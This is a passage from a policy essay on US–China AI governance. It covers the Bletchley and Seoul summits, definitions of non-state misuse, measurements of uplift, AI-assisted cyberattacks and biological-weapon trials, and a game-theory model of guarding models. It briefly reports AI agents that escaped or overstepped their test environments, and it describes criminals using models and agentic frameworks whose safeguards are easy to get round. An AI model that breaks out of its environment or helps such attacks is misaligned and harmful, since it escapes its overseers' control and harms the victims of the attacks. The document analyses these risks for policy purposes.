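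Wu may nevertheless have attended the leaders' meeting. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that in some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain did not name China among the participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. But the Chinese science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing agreement, so it is unclear whether China refused or nobody asked it. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council treat Wu's attendance as settled in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), and thought China's unannounced presence was necessary, given its influence on AI outside the Western democracies.

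China's absence from the testing agreement was less unusual than the attention it received suggests. Eighteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley were not part of the agreement, including India, Brazil, Israel and the Netherlands.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some had said "we shouldn't even invite China" and others that China would never agree to anything. He said both groups were wrong. The second group certainly was, but the summit gives little support to the larger claims for or against including China. It 
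placed no Chinese model under any rule, and it did not test Truss's prediction that China would break its promises, because China made none.

The Declaration does not support the fear that including China would bring illiberal norms. China accepted language on protecting human rights, and its request for open-source sharing is missing from the text. But accepting such language may commit a government to little, since China had already accepted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance. There is somewhat more support for the fear that more members mean weaker rules, because the smaller group agreed on more. But even that group mostly agreed on what it would "plan" to do, so China's presence cannot be the main reason governments promised so little.

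Sunak also announced that every country had agreed to nominate experts for what became the International AI Safety Report, which still has China's backing.

### A network without China

The division between the first and second days at Bletchley continued after the summit. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, the ten countries of the testing agreement and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding document of the network of AI safety institutes. China sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had the strongest open-weight model as of October 2026. An important Chinese developer can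 therefore join a safety agreement without the Chinese government, though its commitments may be only voluntary.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists its initial members as the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

One practical obstacle to inviting China was that it had no single institute to send, which Elmgren and Guest discuss in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. This was probably not decisive, because Australia and Kenya were invited and are also missing from their list of governments that had set up an institute. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests a more political reason, that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the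 Chinese government.

The members' joint work makes China's exclusion easier to defend. They presented the results of a first joint testing exercise, announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and issued a statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems, according to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the US standards agency. Fear of theft is most reasonable when members exchange technical information, as they do in joint testing. The coverage argument hardly applies, because the network could not bind any company, Chinese or American.

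The exclusion is harder to reconcile with the declaration governments had signed at Bletchley a year earlier, in which they resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. DigiChina quotes that phrase and calls China "conspicuously absent" from San Francisco. The members' mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes a forum for technical expertise "from around the world". Two weeks before the meeting, Li and Li (2024) argued in *Can't leave China out of AI*, published in the state-run *China Daily*, that Beijing should help set global norms because of its pivotal role in developing the technology. Like Cleverly's, their argument rested more on the need to include countries with a major role in AI than on the equality of states.

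The members could have offered China a role short of full membership. IAPS outlines a network with a few permanent seats, some rotating ones, and affiliates and observers who contribute but don't make decisions. If China had been an observer, its scientists could have joined discussions of what makes a test reliable but been excluded from those about pathogens.

The harm from China's exclusion is difficult to measure. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own international initiative on testing AI models and invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods, as Tanner and colleagues report. China might have done this even if it had been included. But if the two groups develop different tests, each will find it harder to judge the other's claim that a model is safe.

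Britain has since found another way to talk to China. In May 2026, officials from the two countries held an AI dialogue in Beijing and agreed to cooperate more closely on governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired the dialogue. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) had recommended roughly this kind of contact, limited to dangers such as misuse by non-state actors, while conceding that cooperation with China is often technically inadvisable.

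### When the United States stays out

These arguments all date from a time when the United States took part in global AI governance and the question was whether to include China. By late 2026, the American president was rejecting global rules while the Chinese president was asking for coordination.

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Four days later, just after a summit with Xi, Trump ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

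Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Reports of his speech differ by a word. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation". The first would mean he objects to international rules, and the second that he objects to strict rules of any kind, including American ones. In either version, he opposes global rules with any force. But he added that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management.

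In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to coordinate in preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches. The approaches do differ, but this is weak evidence of what China would accept, because two countries can coordinate without any rules and a country risks little by praising global rules that the other side has already refused.

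The United States still takes part in some international cooperation. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 it joined 34 other countries in signing a statement on AI that favours growth. At home, the administration reviews new models before release, under a scheme that Welch considers voluntary mainly in name. Other countries have no say in these reviews.

In 2023, the coverage argument was used to claim that rules without China were futile. The argument is stronger for rules without the United States, because American companies lead in both models and computing power. Strict rules for Chinese models alone would do nothing about a dangerous ability that appeared first in an American model.

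The argument from legitimacy is weaker because, although a government may well feel committed to rules it helped to write, its successor may not. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network of safety institutes, but the Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for global AI governance. The argument may apply better to China than to the United States, because China has no elections that could bring the government's opponents to power.

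Trump's remark about not opening up broadens the objection about theft. It makes sense for technical secrets, since the leader has more of them to lose, but less sense for a discussion of how governments should report accidents. If Chu is right, the United States also learns less about what China is doing by staying away. Other countries lose more, because most governments have no good source of information on emerging safety risks except the countries leading in AI. In September António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said those countries must share it.

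America's absence from AI forums should worry people who fear Chinese norms. If democracies stopped China at the ITU by organising against it, they will find it harder to do the same in these forums without their most powerful member. The absence also gives China an easy way to look like the responsible power.

The United States has openly refused to sign, which leaves other governments in less doubt than if it had signed and then ignored the text, as Truss expected China to do. But its refusal gives those who want a small group with strict rules a reason to leave it out too. Europeans might get a stricter text without the Americans, though it would lack American backing and the companies at the frontier of AI are American. A text that the United States would sign might add little to the Bletchley Declaration.

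The experts Brookings convened in July 2026 agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of success. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

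## Non-state actors and what AI adds to their abilities

Governments can cooperate on a problem only if they define it the same way. The misuse of AI by non-state actors is hard to define precisely enough to settle whether a particular group or attack counts.

Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This depends on the authority behind an act, regardless of who employs the person, so a government scientist who secretly sells a pathogen is a non-state actor while making the sale. The definition also covers charities, universities and private AI companies, so most non-state actors are no threat.

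Misuse has to be deliberate and harmful, so whether a break-in counts as misuse often depends on permission. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and find weak points before criminals do. A thief who runs an AI tool against a company is misusing it, but a tester hired by that company can run the same tool without misusing it.

### Where the definitions get difficult

Some hackers work both for a government and for themselves. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese nationals over break-ins at more than 100 companies and other organisations. Security researchers call the group APT41, and had concluded that it spied for the Chinese state and also stole from video game companies for its own profit. A single label would misdescribe much of the group's work, so it makes more sense to classify each operation by who ordered it. The articles on state responsibility that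 the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 take a similar approach, holding a state responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

Outsiders can often see that a break-in happened but not who requested it, and the tools used seldom reveal this. For example, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using Artex, the most prominent AI hacking tool of autumn 2026.

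A gang is still a non-state actor if a government tolerates its crimes but does not order them, though the government can be at fault for allowing them. In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice had similarly held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

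The East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) is a Uyghur militant group that China blames for attacks in its Xinjiang region. Nobody claims that it acts for a government, but China and the United States disagree about whether it is a terrorist group, and even about whether it still exists. The UN Security Council put ETIM on its sanctions list in 2002, with American support. In 2020 the United States removed it from one of its own terrorist lists, saying that for more than a decade there had been no credible evidence that the group still existed. The two countries would probably also disagree about whether Uyghur exiles were misusing AI if they used it to translate and publish accounts of detention camps, which Beijing might call extremist propaganda. A shared list of forbidden acts, such as making a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers, would avoid much of this trouble because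 it requires no agreement on who is a terrorist.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also malfunction and do harm that nobody ordered. Examples include the models from Moonshot, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped or overstepped their test environments, at least where nobody had told them to. A single incident can involve both misuse and malfunction. If a thief sends an agent to rob one company and it strays into a hospital's network, the robbery is misuse and the damage to the hospital is a malfunction, though most courts would still hold the thief responsible for that damage.

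Victims may be unable to tell whether a criminal, a spy or nobody sent the software that attacked them. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) lists signs of an AI attack, including very fast decisions and quick changes to requests that have failed. (The Trump administration has ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) These signs suggest that software was making the choices, but they do not show who, if anyone, sent it.

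### What uplift is and how to measure it

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A criminal who uses AI gets no uplift if those tools would have worked just as well. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks, Chan describes two ways uplift can arise. AI can increase the speed and scale of what attackers already do, and it can enable people who lacked the knowledge or resources for large-scale harm to cause it.

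The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and an AI model, sometimes one without its usual safeguards. If a share *p*₀ of the first group succeeds and a share *p*₁ of the second, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Many researchers report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ instead, which can be misleading when success is rare. If AI raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the ratio would be three but the difference only 0.02 percentage points.

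The result also depends on what the control group may use. A comparison with people who have no internet access would exaggerate the uplift, since real attackers can search the web. Because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, trials use harmless substitutes, such as a written plan or a laboratory exercise with safe materials. Someone must then judge how well success at these tasks predicts the ability to make a weapon.

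On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the country's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaws. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The result is important, but a test of what a model can do by itself does not measure uplift, meaning how much more a given gang could do with the model than it does already. Nor does it show whether the gang could get the model to help.

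Even a perfect trial would miss part of the danger if it measured only the chance that an attack succeeds, as trials usually do. The expected number of successful attacks is that chance multiplied by the number of attempts. Suppose a gang breaks into 5% of the companies it tries. If AI lets it try 1,000 companies instead of 100, it will break into about 50 instead of five. A trial that gave every volunteer one company to attack would find no uplift, because the chance of breaking into each company hasn't changed.

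### Qi's five dimensions of risk

Qi Haotian, who replied to Chan as a member of the Chinese delegation, treats uplift as one of five dimensions of the risk. He measures it against an actor's baseline skills, so the same model can help a beginner a great deal and an expert very little. He treats scale and speed as a separate dimension. An attacker who can run hundreds of agents at once no longer has to choose between targets.

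AI also seems to be making attribution (working out who carried out an attack) harder. Analysts have traditionally recognised hacking groups by the software they reuse, but some now see hackers building new software for each attack, as Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, adds that traditional counterterrorism relies on watching physical materials, money and chains of command, but someone working alone with an AI model may leave little trace of any of them.

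Qi's two remaining dimensions concern the setting in which people use AI. One is how AI combines with other sensitive fields, such as biology, chemistry and autonomous weapons. The other is how it combines with gaps in regulation, for example where police and courts in different countries don't work together or where nobody holds online platforms to account.

In Qi's view, AI poses the most serious danger when it combines with other risks. A faked video does limited harm by itself but much more as part of an organised campaign in an already unstable country. AI tools for designing biological molecules are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online.

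This is a helpful list of what to look for, but Qi gives no weights or numbers for the five dimensions, and only uplift is well suited to a controlled experiment. If Qi is right about combinations, though, a government can reduce the danger without changing the AI, for example by supervising laboratories better.

### Cyberattacks

Much of the best evidence from 2025 comes from the companies that run the models, because they can see what their customers ask for. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another user was selling ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this seller could not have built working ransomware without Claude.

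The ransomware case comes about as close to showing uplift as any evidence from real crimes. Still, the evidence is the company's judgement from reading one user's conversations, and nobody knows whether the seller would have found help elsewhere. OpenAI was less alarmed, reporting in October 2025 that malicious users were continuing to "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

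Both companies see only their own customers, so neither report covers criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers. The AI also did not always work as well as the attackers hoped. In a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work but sometimes made up results.

In 2026 attackers began using ready-made software that the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs connect a language model to hacking tools and direct it through an attack, tracking what has worked and what to try next. The developer of one such program, Artex, published it in July 2026 for security testers, and attackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

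The FBI described the results in an alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers had used Artex since at least August against targets that included banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments. Some went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers.

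Artex also shows how hard such tools are to withdraw. The developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but others had already copied it, and a commercial version is on sale. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. A later count found 8,427 that had appeared between June and 24 November, including 7,596 that first appeared after the removal. ThreatRoundup warns that some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so neither total is a count of attackers.

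On 24 November three NCSC officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The consequences ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems. None of the weaknesses exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Martin quotes the officials as saying that the tools offer "no new capability" to the typical attacker and, in the same post, that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". Chan's distinction reconciles the two statements, because the attackers are doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly.

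This is roughly what the NCSC forecast in May 2025, when it said AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective and efficient, so that attacks would become more frequent and intense. Its annual review for 2026, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. If so, better AI should first lead to more of the existing kinds of crime, such as theft and extortion.

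Attacks may still be rising much less than the opportunities for them. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws, many found with AI, in a single update. But experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate in early November, when the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

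Officials disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. The FBI thinks Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. In a post described in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, instead linked the danger to AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". They may both be right, since Whitehouse was writing about finding and exploiting hidden flaws on a large scale, whereas Artex mostly exploits flaws that targets could already have fixed.

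An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina supports the FBI's view. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described the attack at a hacker conference. According to Loui, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no further instruction. The agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI, often using older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Loui did not say how many similar attempts fail.

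On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to AI hacking tools in general. It said attackers had used them since at least October in campaigns worldwide against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. It called these attacks "largely automated", though people still choose the targets. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Another American agency, which is responsible for cybersecurity, had reported "numerous" such attacks that week. The warning is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are widespread, but poor evidence of their number or the share carried out by non-state actors. That share may vary with the target. States were behind three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to June 2026,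 Horne said in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has some of the few hard numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52, an increase of nearly eightfold or more. Over about half a year, attacks and accidents exposed the data of some 260 million people. That total is more than twice Japan's population because it counts the same person again with each new breach.

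AI probably explains a good part of the increase. South Korea was hit at the same time, as Sim and Teo (2026) report in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, and the timing fits the spread of Artex. One plausible mechanism is that AI has removed the language barrier that used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, according to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*.

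But 830 breach reports to the regulator need not mean 830 attacks. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), also from Nippon.com, points to one reason. If a hacker breaks into a payroll firm with 50 clients, many of those clients may have to file their own reports. Companies may also look harder for intruders, and report more of what they find, when breaches are in the news. In many of these cases, people only suspect that attackers used AI.

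Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many attacks AI has caused, rather than just made easier. AI caused an attack if the attack would not have happened, or would have failed, without it. Suppose one gang would have robbed ten companies without AI and robs the same ten in half the time with it, while a second gang would have robbed none without AI and robs ten with it. Incident reports would list 20 AI-assisted attacks, but AI caused only ten of them. This matters for policy because keeping AI from the first gang would do little to protect its victims.

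The count of AI-assisted attacks has errors in both directions. Attacks that use the new frameworks are easy to notice, so defenders may find more of them than of quieter attacks. A careful attacker who uses AI only to write better emails may never appear in the figures.

### Biological weapons

Chan considers biological weapons a particularly concerning use of AI by non-state actors. A model without sufficient guardrails could guide someone with no training through planning and producing a dangerous agent, and specialised design tools could help make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people. Chan gives no example of anyone who has done this, so the evidence for biology consists mostly of trials and tests.

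The early trials found little evidence that AI would help someone plan a biological attack. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher for accuracy than those with the internet alone, by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but both differences could have been due to chance. The same month, the American research organisation RAND reported that teams using AI to plan a mock biological attack produced plans no more workable than those of teams without it.

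Models then improved. In May 2025 Anthropic asked people without special expertise to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small and each average had a margin of error of 13 points, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to a would-be attacker, and released it with stricter protections.

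Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had scores from experts without AI on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

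The advantage AI gives novices nearly disappears in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

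The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and there are signs of one. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

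According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. But it does not claim that AI has made an attack likely, because there are practical obstacles to producing such a weapon.

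### Materials and skill

Sceptics think those obstacles matter more than information. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state and terrorist programmes and found that many failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working beside someone who already has it. Written instructions did not replace it, and secrecy made it harder to share.

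The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that failed to use biological weapons despite having money, trained scientists and several years to work undisturbed. It tried both anthrax and botulinum toxin, but the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines, and its attempts with the toxin failed too. The cult did kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with sarin, a chemical weapon.

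The laboratory trial fits the sceptics' case. People who had become four times as accurate on paper did not do far better at the bench, as they should have if information were the bottleneck. Materials are a further obstacle, which none of these trials tested because the organisers supplied whatever the volunteers needed. A terrorist would have to obtain the materials without attracting attention.

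AI may nevertheless be starting to supply some of the tacit knowledge. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) consists of practical laboratory problems that are hard to solve by searching the web. OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though each expert answered questions from their own speciality. A novice still needs manual skill and has to notice that something has gone wrong before asking about it. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so its result is probably a lower limit on how much AI could help a novice today.

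Hacking needs no pathogens and very little equipment, so the argument about materials and skill does not apply to it. An AI agent can retry a failed attack within seconds, whereas a novice may lose a week to a failed culture.

The trials with novices also cannot show how much AI would add to the abilities of people who already have both. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, the sender was a non-state actor who was employed by the government and had worked with anthrax for years.

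## The argument that China and the United States share a security interest

An attacker who wants help from AI needs a capable model, and American and Chinese companies make most of them. Some scholars in both countries conclude that the two governments have a common interest in what those models will do for strangers. Chan and Zheng, who sit on opposite sides of the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks, make the case most fully. Neither sets it out in premises, but it comes to roughly this:

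1. Terrorists, criminals and lone attackers who use AI can do serious harm in both China and the United States.
2. They can use models from either country.
3. So neither country can protect itself by guarding only its own models.
4. Limiting what third parties can do with AI does not change the balance of power between the two.
5. Therefore each is better off if both guard their models than if neither does.

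Guarding a model could mean training it to refuse dangerous requests, closing the accounts of people who misuse it, or not publishing its weights. The argument is based on self-interest and does not depend on friendly relations between the two countries. One supporter, Teng, quoted in China Daily (2026), describes cooperation as "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

### How well the premises hold up

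Both countries are exposed to criminals. In November 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit attacked the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted some trading in US Treasury bonds. Nobody has linked that attack to AI, but it harmed both a Chinese bank and an American market.

Zheng goes further and says the two countries' perceptions of the threat overlap heavily, though the overlap varies by subject. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) finds common ground on preventing the theft of model weights, which would give thieves a closed model without its safeguards. It finds much less common ground on dangerously persuasive AI, a widespread worry in the United States that gets little recognition in China. In September 2026 Sun Chenghao listed the shared risks as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI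 agents, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Cyberattacks and biological risks are also the kinds of misuse that most worry American officials, so the disagreement over persuasion may not matter much.

But some of the threats China fears come from the United States itself. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials at first suspected hype when Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a few users. Then they began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse. Such practices would address only part of China's worry, since they would keep Mythos from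 a criminal gang but not from an American intelligence agency.

The claim that attackers can use either country's models is the best supported of the five. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points out that people anywhere can misuse a model, whether a company builds it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The extortionist who robbed 17 organisations in 2025 used an American model, but Chinese models are now good enough to be an alternative. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that within a day replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That leaderboard ranks models on building web pages, which is quite different from hacking into banks. Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it would need about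 1.4 terabytes of memory even in heavily compressed form, or 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, but a gang can rent those chips.

Neither country can therefore keep AI from attackers by itself, but each may still be able to protect itself by making its hospitals and banks harder to attack.

The weakest premise concerns the balance of power. Zheng calls the issue one of technical governance and says the aim is not to constrain either country's AI development. There is good reason to agree, because both governments can run models without safeguards. A safeguard on a public model therefore restrains gangs without affecting either state's own hackers.

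Keeping AI from malicious actors may burden the two countries unequally, though. An American company that sells access to a closed model can add a filter, while a Chinese company that gives its model's weights away might have to stop doing so. A rule that kept the strongest hacking models from the public would also favour the country with the strongest private ones, at present the United States. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, wants Washington to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. Even such purely defensive help can disadvantage the United States, because once China repairs a flaw in its telephone network, American spies can no longer use it.

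*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint safety work could advance a rival's abilities or expose sensitive information. These risks are small for a promise not to help novices make pathogens, because neither state would have to give up anything it wants. They are larger for cooperation that involves hacking or open weights.

### An invented example of safety arbitrage

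Chan calls it "safety arbitrage" when attackers turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. The hypothetical example below uses made-up numbers to illustrate the incentives.

Suppose that 100 attackers want help from AI, and only China and the United States make models good enough to provide it. If neither country guards its models, all 100 attackers get help. If only one does, most attackers switch to the other country's models, and 90 still get help. If both do, only the 10 who get around the safeguards get help. Each attacker who gets help does one unit of harm, and the harm falls equally on the two countries.

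Each country then suffers 50 units of harm if neither guards, 45 if one does and 5 if both do. A country that guards alone reduces its own harm by 5 units, while one that joins a partner already guarding reduces it by 40. Guarding also causes losses, such as fewer sales and slower releases. The table shows one country's total loss, which is its share of the harm plus any losses from guarding.

| Cost of guarding | Neither guards | Only this country guards | Only the other guards | Both guard |
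|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| 15 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| 42 | 50 | 87 | 45 | 47 |

At a cost of 3, each country guards whatever the other does, so they need no agreement.

If guarding costs 15, each country guards only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country gains by changing its choice alone, whether both are guarding or neither is. The expectation need not be strong. Guarding saves a country 5 if the other does not guard and 40 if it does, so if *p* is the probability that the other guards, the expected saving is 5(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, or 5 + 35*p*. That is more than 15 whenever *p* is above two-sevenths, about 29%. A government should therefore guard even if it sees only a one-in-three chance that its rival will keep its word.

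At 42, each country is tempted to leave the work to the other. If its partner guards, it loses 45 by doing nothing and 47 by guarding too. Both therefore do nothing and lose 50 each, when they would lose only 47 each if both guarded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to solve it each side must be able to check what the other is doing and respond if it cheats, because a promise is not enough.

With these numbers, the dilemma arises only if guarding costs between 40 and 45. Above 45, even joint guarding is not worth the cost. The range is narrow because a country that free-rides by leaving its models unguarded supplies its own attackers, so it gains little.

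Some real safeguards probably fit an assurance game and others a prisoner's dilemma. A company loses few customers by refusing to explain how to grow a pathogen, and several developers introduced such safeguards without a treaty. Withholding weights could be very expensive for a company whose business depends on open models. In Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Chan proposes nonbinding guidelines, which would be enough in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

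Even in an assurance game, people often fail to reach the better outcome. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes experiments in which each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest number picked largely determines what everyone earns. Everyone does best if all pick 7, which earns each of them 130. Picking 1 guarantees 70, while picking 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only 10. Over repeated rounds, the average number picked fell below 2.

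Their explanation is that players allow for one another's mistakes. If each player slips one time in 20, a player with seven partners will meet at least one slip in about 30% of rounds, compared with 5% for a player with one partner. Two governments are therefore better placed to coordinate than a large group. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil introduced this game in 1990, most pairs that stayed together settled on 7.

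### Unequal harm and other suppliers

One country may be far more exposed than the other. Suppose it leaves its partner with only 15% of the harm. If the more exposed country already guards, its partner would save 12 units by guarding too, less than the cost of 15, so the partner won't guard however much it trusts the other. The more exposed country bears 85% of the harm but would save only 8.5 units by guarding alone, so it won't guard either.

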